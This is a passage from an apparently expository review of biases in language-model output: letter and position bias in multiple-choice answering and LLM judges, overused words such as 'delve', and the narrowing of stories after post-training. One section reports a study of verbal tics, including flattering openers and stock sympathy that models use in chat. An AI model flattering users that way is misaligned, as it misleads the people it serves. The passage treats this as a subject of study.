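The correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, PriDe, uses real questions and cancels out their content. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

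P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option at that letter

The method has five steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, for example 5%, and ask each one in every rotation of its options.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has stood at every letter once, so the content adds the same amount to each letter's average.
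3. Apply the softmax to these averages, which gives the model's preference on that question.
4. Average the preferences over the sample.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the average preference for that letter, and rescale.

Suppose a question has two options, heat and light. When heat is option A, the model gives A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. When light is option A, it gives A 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 4 and 1 is 2, so the model prefers the letter A by 2 to 1. It must also favor heat over light by 2 to 1, since the two preferences multiply to 4 in the first order and cancel to 1 in the second. If the model gives A 60% on a new question, dividing its odds of 1.5 by 2 gives corrected odds of 0.75, which makes B the more likely answer at 57%.

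PriDe doesn't require the correct answers, but it assumes that reordering the options doesn't change the model's underlying probability for each answer and that one average preference applies to every question. It also can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because rotating the answer texts leaves the letter A in first place.

Ok and colleagues tested PriDe on 41 versions of open models with 12 sets of questions. For questions with at least three options, moving the correct answers from the best letter to the worst changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average, and PriDe reduced this difference to 9.6 points. The flip rate hardly changed, because the answers still depended on the order of the options, but they were spread somewhat more evenly over the letters.

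Another method asks each question in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities each option receives. This reduced the range to 8.2 points and lowered the flip rate. But it raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

They also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. In the decoded sentences in the previous section, the preference also mattered most where the evidence was weak.

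### How attention can favour a place

A preference for a letter token needs no special mechanism, since a network can learn to give any token a higher probability. A preference for a position may come partly from the architecture. Almost all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from the tokens it can access. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that a causal mask blocks access to all later tokens, because otherwise the network could look up the next token during training instead of predicting it.

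The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first token contributes 33% of the information in the third after one layer. In the second layer, the third token averages over all three again, but the second token now also contains information from the first, so the first token's share rises to 61%. After a third layer, it is 79%.

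*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this does not depend on equal attention. Under its assumptions, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, and the share of every other token shrinks exponentially. The proof relies on the fact that the softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero.

Position encodings, which tell the network where tokens stand, can pull the other way. One kind subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, so that nearby text counts for more. Wu and colleagues show that after t layers, the influence of a token x places back is, up to constant factors, the number of routes by which its information can arrive multiplied by a penalty for distance:

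(t + x choose x) · e^(−mx)

Moving one token further back multiplies the number of routes by (t + x + 1)/(x + 1) and the penalty factor by e^(−m). Influence is greatest where these two effects cancel, about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens back for t = 10 layers and 190 for t = 20. More layers therefore favour earlier text, and a stronger penalty favours recent text. Rotary position encoding, a widely used alternative, rotates the vectors that determine attention scores by an angle that depends on position. It has a similar but much weaker effect.

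The proofs concern a simplified network in which each layer has one attention mechanism and nothing else. Real transformers have several per layer, along with other processing steps and connections that carry a token's own information forward. Wu and colleagues also assume that the weights stay within fixed bounds, and their main analysis of rotary encoding uses only its slowest rotation.

Researchers trained small networks on an artificial task to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the data. Each network saw eight labelled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. In one experiment, the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the data favoured none. The networks still did better when the match came early, and this difference grew with the number of layers. Both kinds of position encoding tested reduced the difference.

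In another experiment, the match was always first or last. Networks with position encodings then did best at both ends and worst in the middle, a pattern also found in large language models with long prompts. It did not appear when the data favoured no place, or with the other uneven arrangements that Wu and colleagues tried. So the architecture can produce a preference for early text even when the data favours no place, but the U-shaped pattern also needed data that favoured both ends. The experiments do not measure how much the architecture and the data each contributed, and a figure from such small networks would not apply to a model trained on ordinary text.

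The theory also does not yet explain why a model picks a particular multiple-choice answer. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions or the question, not to option A. Different models with causal masks favour different letters, so the mask alone cannot explain why Falcon-40B favoured C.

### Current models on multiple-choice questions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving every correct answer to the same letter. The table gives the difference in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst letters. The first two rows are from Zheng and colleagues.

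| Model | Direct answer | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The difference has shrunk in the largest models, though not steadily. Worked examples in the prompt could make it large again, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's figure for direct answers from 1.6 to 10.1. The difference was also larger in some languages other than English. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step about questions in Chinese, its accuracy varied by 20.8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to position in English and the other languages when it reasoned at length before answering.

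Li and colleagues also placed the one document that contained an answer at different positions among 20 documents. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 points depending on the position. They cite an earlier study of this kind in which GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points. Most of the models still did slightly better when the document was near the beginning or the end.

As with the ciphers, higher accuracy can hide a preference without weakening it. Ok and colleagues point out that accuracy limits the number of flips. With four options, the flip rate cannot exceed four times the error rate, so a model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of the questions. Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from newer models answering more questions correctly. Content-free questions would help settle this, but Li and colleagues did not use them.

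### Models that judge two answers

Developers often use a language model to decide which of two answers is better. There may be no clearly right choice, which leaves more room for a preference for one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models compare pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the answer in a given position 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a percentage point of that rate. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, more than the older GPT-4o at 4.5, and the small Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so repeating a judgment in the same order would not reveal its bias.

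Norman and colleagues also measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdicts of sixteen of the judges. The median was 9% on one set of comparisons and 17% on a harder one, compared with the 25% to 50% they cite from earlier studies. They switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, and leaving it on might have reduced the figures further.

Other recent studies report much higher rates. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in models' answers, tested eight judges and found that swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% for the best judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 79% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts.

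The same model's preference can also differ greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in the tests by Norman and colleagues. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary was shown second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever was shown first both times in only one.

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in how close the answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models judge which of two texts was easier for students, and found the effect mostly in pairs that human raters had ranked close together. A dataset with many close pairs will produce more reversals, even with the same judge. So the bias has shrunk for the best judges on some standard comparisons, but not reliably for judges in general.

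The order of answers can also affect training when the reward comes from a model that compares them. A judge's preference for the second answer mostly adds errors to close comparisons when the order is random, but it rewards one kind of answer if that kind always comes second. One remedy, described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is to reward the judge during its own training for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct.

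## Overused words such as "delve"

In 2020, the word "delves" appeared about once in every five million words of biomedical abstracts. In the first months of 2024, it appeared almost 70 times as often. "Underscores", "intricate" and "showcasing" also became more common. The suspected cause was ChatGPT, which many scientists had begun to use for writing. Word choice is a convenient output tendency to study because a program can count words and compare the counts with decades of human text from before chatbots, but it is harder to find out why a model uses a particular word so often.

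### Finding the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, used 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, to calculate how much each word's frequency changed between 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words showed a statistically significant rise. Many of these rises had an ordinary explanation. For example, "omicron" became more common because it is the name of a coronavirus variant. They worked down from the largest percentage increases, discarding such words, until they had 50 whose rise they could not explain.

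An unexplained rise in a word's frequency may have a cause other than language models. For example, "mash" became ten times as frequent, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had GPT-3.5 summarise each one, then write a new abstract from the summary, as a scientist might have done at the time. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more frequent in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the originals. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of them.

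| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183.2 | 23.0 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60.4 | 1,048.9 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163.0 | 316.1 |
| advancements | 12.5 | 47.2 | 319.4 | 407.6 |
| boasts | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, used "delves" about an eighth as often as GPT-3.5 and "underscores" 17 times as often. OpenAI may have tried to reduce the use of "delve", or raters may have grown tired of it. The test could also explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o-mini worked from GPT-3.5's summaries and was told to act as a leading scientist. Either way, a list of overused words applies to particular models and goes out of date.

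### Data, architecture and post-training

A model that had only learned the frequencies in its training text would use "delves" about as often as that text does. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training text, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources, including preprint abstracts, news, Wikipedia and PubMed. "Delves" occurred between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million words in these collections, compared with 183 in GPT-3.5's abstracts. A request for scientific prose doesn't explain the difference, because real scientific abstracts rarely contained the word. But Juzek and Ward could not check the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning, which may have used the word often.

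To test architecture and algorithms as possible causes, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share a network design. They gave both versions the human abstracts and GPT-3.5's rewrites, and measured per-word entropy, which they use to gauge how unpredictable a text is to a model. The base model scored similarly on both, with 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on the rewrites. The chat model scored 1.051 on the human abstracts and 0.886 on the rewrites. Something in post-training had made GPT-3.5's style more predictable to Llama, and the versions' shared design cannot by itself explain that change.

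The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 21 words, because the rewritten abstracts differed from the originals in many other ways. It also can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, because the chat model had been through both. The Llama 3 chat model's two scores were nearly identical (1.174 and 1.165), though post-training had again lowered the score for GPT-3.5's text more than the score for the originals.

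### Do raters prefer these words?

If human feedback is responsible, people who compare two answers should tend to choose the one with the overused words. Juzek and Ward first tested this with 201 participants in India, who saw pairs of short abstracts written by GPT-3.5. Both abstracts in each pair described the same paper, but one contained at least three of the 21 overused words and the other contained none. In half of the 30 test pairs, the abstract with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence.

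Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Juzek and Ward then analysed the "delve" pairs separately, which they had not planned to do. Participants rejected the abstract that opened with "delve" about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is too close to an even split to be good evidence of a preference with 607 ratings in all.

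Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing. People who rated answers before ChatGPT's release could not have disliked the word for that reason, so the study's result is poor evidence of what those earlier raters preferred. The method also put the overused words at a disadvantage. GPT-3.5 had to fit "surpasses" into abstracts about studies where nothing surpassed anything else, which made the abstracts read worse.

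For their second study, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and compared their continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Some increases were due to the small sample. For example, "radar" rose 27-fold because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct's continuations stayed on that subject. Still, of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

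They then gave each word a score:

score(word) = percentage increase from base to Instruct / 1000

"Underscore", whose use rose 2,829%, scores 2.8, while "of", whose use rose 2%, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward kept versions of 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained any of the original 21 words, to avoid the backlash against "delve". For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one. They used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score, adjusting two pairs so that their texts matched in length. The high-scoring texts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

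Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries of the Global South, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Juzek and Ward asked each participant to read 20 test pairs and choose the text they preferred overall. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the text with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

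Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, 52.4%, with a z-value of 33.2, but that value compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could be chance by the usual standard.

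The preference, if real, is large enough to affect a model's word use. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the word-rich text is 2.6 times as likely, relative to the other text, as it was in the reference model. However, "underscore" became 29 times as frequent in Llama, and that increase would need a β of about 0.03 even if the word alone accounted for the whole reward gap. The example responses may well have contributed to the increase, and so may some other feature of the preferred texts, such as their syntax.

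"Nuanced" is an exception. One use of it adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring texts. Participants chose the high-scoring text 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. Yet Instruct used the word more than 80 times as often as the base model. If Llama's own raters had disliked "nuanced", their choices should have made it rarer. Perhaps they rated responses before the word had a reputation, or the overuse came from the example responses.

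### The English of the annotators

A popular explanation is that "delve" belongs to the everyday English of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. Juzek and Ward credit the idea to the journalist Alex Hern, who wrote about outsourced African labour and "AI English" in the *Guardian* in April 2024. The explanation usually refers to Nigerian English. Kenya is also mentioned because *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. But removing toxic content is a different job from choosing the better-written of two answers.

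Juzek and Ward looked for the dialect in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries, and did not find the 21 words especially common in any of them. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the collections contain about a million words, and "delve" occurs between one and four times per million words in larger collections of general and scientific text. A dialect that used it twice as often would add only a few occurrences, too few to distinguish from chance.

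The rating studies don't settle the matter either. Most participants in the second one were African and seemed to prefer the overused words, which could be support, but Juzek and Ward had removed every text containing "delve" and had no participants from Britain or the United States for comparison. The switch from "delves" to "underscores" between two OpenAI models is also hard to explain by dialect, which doesn't change that fast, although a company can change its raters or filter out a word.

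Confirming this explanation would first require records of who compared the answers, which OpenAI has not published. A much larger collection of Nigerian or Kenyan formal writing from before 2022 would then have to contain "delve" more often than similar writing from elsewhere. Raters from those countries would also have to favour the word more than other raters do, on the same pairs and for the same pay, though an experiment run now would probably need a less notorious word than "delve". To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points between the two groups, the experiment would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each. The last step would be to train one model on each group's choices and count how often the word appears in each model's output.

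Other explanations don't involve dialect. Hurried raters who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case raters in Manchester and Lagos would make similar choices. Raters' age might matter too. They tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have picked up an ongoing change in the language. Juzek and Ward leave all of these possibilities open.

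### Words and phrases that models overuse now

More recent evidence points to plainer words. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, compared human writing with the output of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using six families of small open models. The models continued abstracts published between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers checked whether each word appeared in a 50-word stretch of the continuation. The tuned models overused "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight", "crucial", "enhance" and "strategy", as well as function words such as "these".

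To estimate how much of the overuse arose after pretraining, they used the shares of human (H), base-model (B) and tuned-model (I) stretches that contained the word:

shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word appears in 10% of stretches written by humans, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the tuned model's. The tuned model exceeds the base model by 8 points and the base model exceeds humans by 2, so the shift is 8 minus 2, or 6 points. Averaged over the six families, tuned models used "furthermore" more than human authors did by 7.7 points, and the shift was 7.5, so nearly all of the overuse arose in post-training. Tuned models overused "suggest" by 9.3 points, but base models already overused it by 9.6.

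The base models' overuse of "suggest" may be partly due to sampling, because Juzek and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of zero, which exaggerates wording that is already common. They attribute the shift to preference learning, although the tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. The formula subtracts percentages, so it favours common words over rare ones like "delve", which can become many times as frequent and still appear in few stretches of text.

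*The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on repeated phrases in chat, using 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese put to eight models from different companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The most frequent English tics were "Absolutely!" and "That's a great question!", followed by "It's important to note" and "delve". The Chinese tics were more emotional and included an assurance that the model was "right here, not hiding, not dodging, ready to catch you". Tics appeared in 55% of responses to requests for emotional support but only 9% of translations, and their rate roughly doubled over a conversation of 20 turns.

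The study combines its measurements into a single index:

0.3 × share of responses with a tic + 0.2 × (1 − variety of vocabulary) + 0.3 × flattery and stock sympathy + 0.2 × repetition

Scores ranged from 0.295 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.590 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures need independent confirmation. Wu and colleagues say they collected all the responses between 1 and 15 March 2026, but one of the eight models is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*. They also say Claude had the lowest sycophancy score, but DeepSeek's score is lower in their table, and they have not released the raw responses. The phrases are a plausible list of current habits, but the ranking of models is not reliable. Wu and colleagues also attribute the tics to human feedback, but they did not test any base models.

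Models from different companies also converge on the same words. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. Recurring character names in stories and OpenAI's trouble with goblin metaphors are also examples of narrow vocabulary, though they arose in different ways.

### The moving human baseline

Whether a word counts as overused depends on the human text used for comparison, and that text is changing. The same GPT-3.5 output contained "delves" at about 870 times the rate in abstracts from 2020 but only 13 times the rate in abstracts from 2024. A model compared with current writing could therefore appear to have stopped overusing a word only because its users had started using it more.

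Overused words appear in newer abstracts both because models wrote some of the text and because people have adopted the words from reading such text. Counting words in publications can't separate these causes. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts that found a marked increase in such wording after ChatGPT's release. Unscripted speech is better evidence of adoption, and Juzek and colleagues cite studies that found words associated with AI becoming more common in speech too. They add that the cause remains uncertain, since some of these words were spreading anyway.

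Using human text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the baseline avoids the drift, but that baseline gets older every year. The models themselves still learn from newer text. If earlier chatbots make "underscore" common on the web, later base models will use it more before any rater has seen their answers. Researchers who compare those base models with their tuned versions would then attribute the habit to pretraining, even if it began with the rewards given to an earlier model.

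## Repetitive stories and the loss of variety after training

Language models tend to produce much the same story when asked to "write a story", even though the request leaves nearly everything open. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five versions of this request, 1,000 times per version, and collected 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them and "keeper" in 48.1%. In one example, a man named Elias has tended a lighthouse at the edge of the world for forty years.

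The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Hamilton and Mimno had another model list each story's names, occupations and settings. They kept the words that at least two of the four models used, then used a statistical procedure to pick out the most frequent ones. This left 11 words: "lighthouse", the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and seven occupations. At least one of them appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

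Some of these words, such as "baker" and "mayor", are ordinary, so the figure needs a human comparison. In 272,600 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, the numbers of stories containing each of the 11 words add up to 3,890, so at most 1.4% of the human stories contained any of them.

Lighthouses were more common across the models' stories than any one character name. Gemini usually named its hero Elias, GPT-5.4 Mini used Mara, and OLMo used Elara. Claude rarely used any of these names, but it mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models did and titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". An explanation has to cover both the loss of variety, which the literature calls mode collapse, and the particular words each model favors.

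### Searching the training data

OLMo 3's developers have published its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the words. They also searched 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives occurrences per million words, with OLMo's own stories in the first column.

| Word | OLMo 3's stories | Published novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training |
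|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| keeper | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Neither novels nor web fiction come close to OLMo's rates. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 had at least one of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages:

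| Stage | Stories | With at least one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The stages add up to 3,010 stories, slightly fewer than the paper's total. Most of the stories came from collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those had one of the words. In a set of exercises on following several instructions at once, the share was 20.4%.

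These counts make the post-training data a possible source. The frequency ranking of the names also supports this. OLMo used Elara most, then Elias, then Mara, which matches their ranking in post-training fiction and reverses their ranking in web fiction. However, two rankings of three names would match by chance one time in six.

The counts do not prove that these stories caused the habit. OLMo used "lighthouse" about 190 times as often as the post-training fiction does, so copying the frequencies would not have produced that rate. "Keeper" is rarer in post-training fiction than in web fiction. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the accepted response in each DPO pair, but DPO trains on the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. If the rejected responses mentioned lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs may not have made lighthouses more likely. In reinforcement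 learning, a model trains on its own rollouts, so the stories in the reinforcement learning dataset may have had little influence.

A direct test would be to retrain OLMo twice, once without the 3,053 stories and once without 3,053 others. If lighthouses became rarer only in the first case, those stories would be a cause. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain any models, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates what their study shows by calling it an "end-to-end attribution".

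The reweighting formula from the first section shows that a small preference could have produced the missing amplification. Suppose that 1% of a reference model's stories contain a lighthouse and 50% of the trained model's do. The odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99, which requires a reward gap of β · ln 99. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.46, and raters would have to prefer the lighthouse story 61% of the time. Whether they do is unknown. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may favour the most innocuous stories, because much of the fiction in OLMo's post-training data involved copyrighted characters or adult content. They don't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why training would favour lighthouse keepers over the many other innocuous characters.

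### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose a more general cause, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to think better of text that is easy to read. If raters share this tendency, they will favour conventional responses whatever the subject. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

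Here r_true is how well the response does the task, α is the strength of the preference for familiar text, and ε(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. The reference model's log-probability is a proxy for familiarity, since a model trained on a large amount of text gives conventional wording a high probability.

At the optimum of training, each response's probability is π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The familiarity term contributes exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The ε(x) term cancels in the rescaling. This leaves

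π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three stories are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely story has gone from half of the responses to more than three quarters, although it is no better than the others. Without the familiarity term, the three stories would have received equal rewards and kept their original ratios. This is like lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that the change applies to whole responses and stays in the weights.

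To test whether raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

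This is good evidence that raters favour likelier text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity and organisation, and a well-organised response may be both likelier and more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the likelier one 54% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons did not control for correctness. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, so the tendency is not confined to people.

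The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For an 800-token story, an α of 0.57 fitted to the average is equivalent to 0.57/800, or about 0.0007, for the whole response. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.007 rather than 6.7.

Such a small exponent can still have a large effect when two responses differ throughout. A difference of one standard deviation in average log-probability multiplied the odds that raters preferred the likelier response by about 1.42. At the optimum, with β at 0.1, this factor is raised to the tenth power, which multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by about 33. The effect almost disappears when only one word differs. If one name is ten times as likely as another and the two stories are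 otherwise the same, the ratio rises from 10 to about 10.2.

### Can typicality explain Elias?

OLMo used the name Elara 78 times as often as Mara, although Mara is seven times as common in web fiction. A preference for what is typical of pretraining text cannot explain this if a name's overall frequency is a fair guide to how likely a base model is to use it in a story. Such a preference would sharpen the probabilities by raising them to a power, which doesn't change their order, so Mara would still be more common.

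The explanation is more plausible if the names became likely during supervised fine-tuning, because the reference model for preference optimisation is normally the model after that stage. The figures for the three names fit this account surprisingly well. In the fiction in the post-training data, Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias and 5.0 times as common as Mara. Raising these ratios to the power 2.75 gives about 7 and 83, close to the ratios of 7.4 and 78 in OLMo's stories.

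That may be a coincidence, since the calculation adjusts one number to fit two ratios. The calculation also leaves out the many ordinary names for which Hamilton and Mimno give no post-training rates. If Sarah or Thomas is more common than Elara in that fiction, sharpening alone could not have put Elara first. The HelpSteer estimate also implies an exponent far below 2.75 for a single name, so the raters in that dataset would not have produced this much sharpening, and most of it would have to come from some other part of training.

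A simple check would be to generate stories with the checkpoints that OLMo's developers saved after each training stage and count the names. If Elara is already common after supervised fine-tuning, the example responses introduced the name, and the next step is to find out who wrote them. Other language models wrote many of OLMo 3's examples, so the tendency may have passed from one model to the next. In that case, it began in the training of a model whose data nobody outside the company that trained it can search.

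### The loss at each stage of OLMo 3's training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in general using checkpoints from several versions of OLMo, all trained from one base model. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL, but on different data. The RL-Zero versions went through only RL.

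The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They measured variety by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between responses to the same prompt. For Think, they compared only the final answers, without the written reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

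| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used. Instruct lost more in that stage (38 points) than in preference optimisation (23 points). Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, another open model. The base model scored 45.4% on their measure of variety in poems. With direct requests, the model scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before the stage in which a preference for typical text could have an effect. Typicality bias may explain some of the later narrowing, but it cannot be the main cause in these models.

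Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to the example responses. Think trained on about 2.3 million examples with answers written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the resulting model and added 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Variety rose from 38% to 62% of the base model's, so fine-tuning can also restore variety.

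The number of teachers is a plausible reason for the difference, but Instruct's examples also had no written reasoning and included calls to software tools, which could also explain it. To isolate the effect of the number of teachers, someone would have to train one copy of a model on responses from two teachers and another on responses from ten, with the same prompts and the same kind of response.

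*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that narrow examples cause the loss. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label features such as the genre, the location and the main character's name. Larger base models produced more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, variety fell as they added examples and as the model fitted those examples more closely. A larger model can match its training examples better, including their narrow choice of subjects.

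They then changed the training to stop a model from learning that choice. During pretraining, each document began with a few labels, such as its topic and the people in it. The labels remained during fine-tuning, but the training program computed no loss on them, so the model learned how to write a response on a given subject without learning which subjects were most common in the examples. When it later received a prompt, it wrote labels first and then a response to fit them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the fine-tuned model's stories and the base model's. Most of the loss of variety in that model therefore came from learning the examples' subjects, and changes in style or format alone would not explain it.

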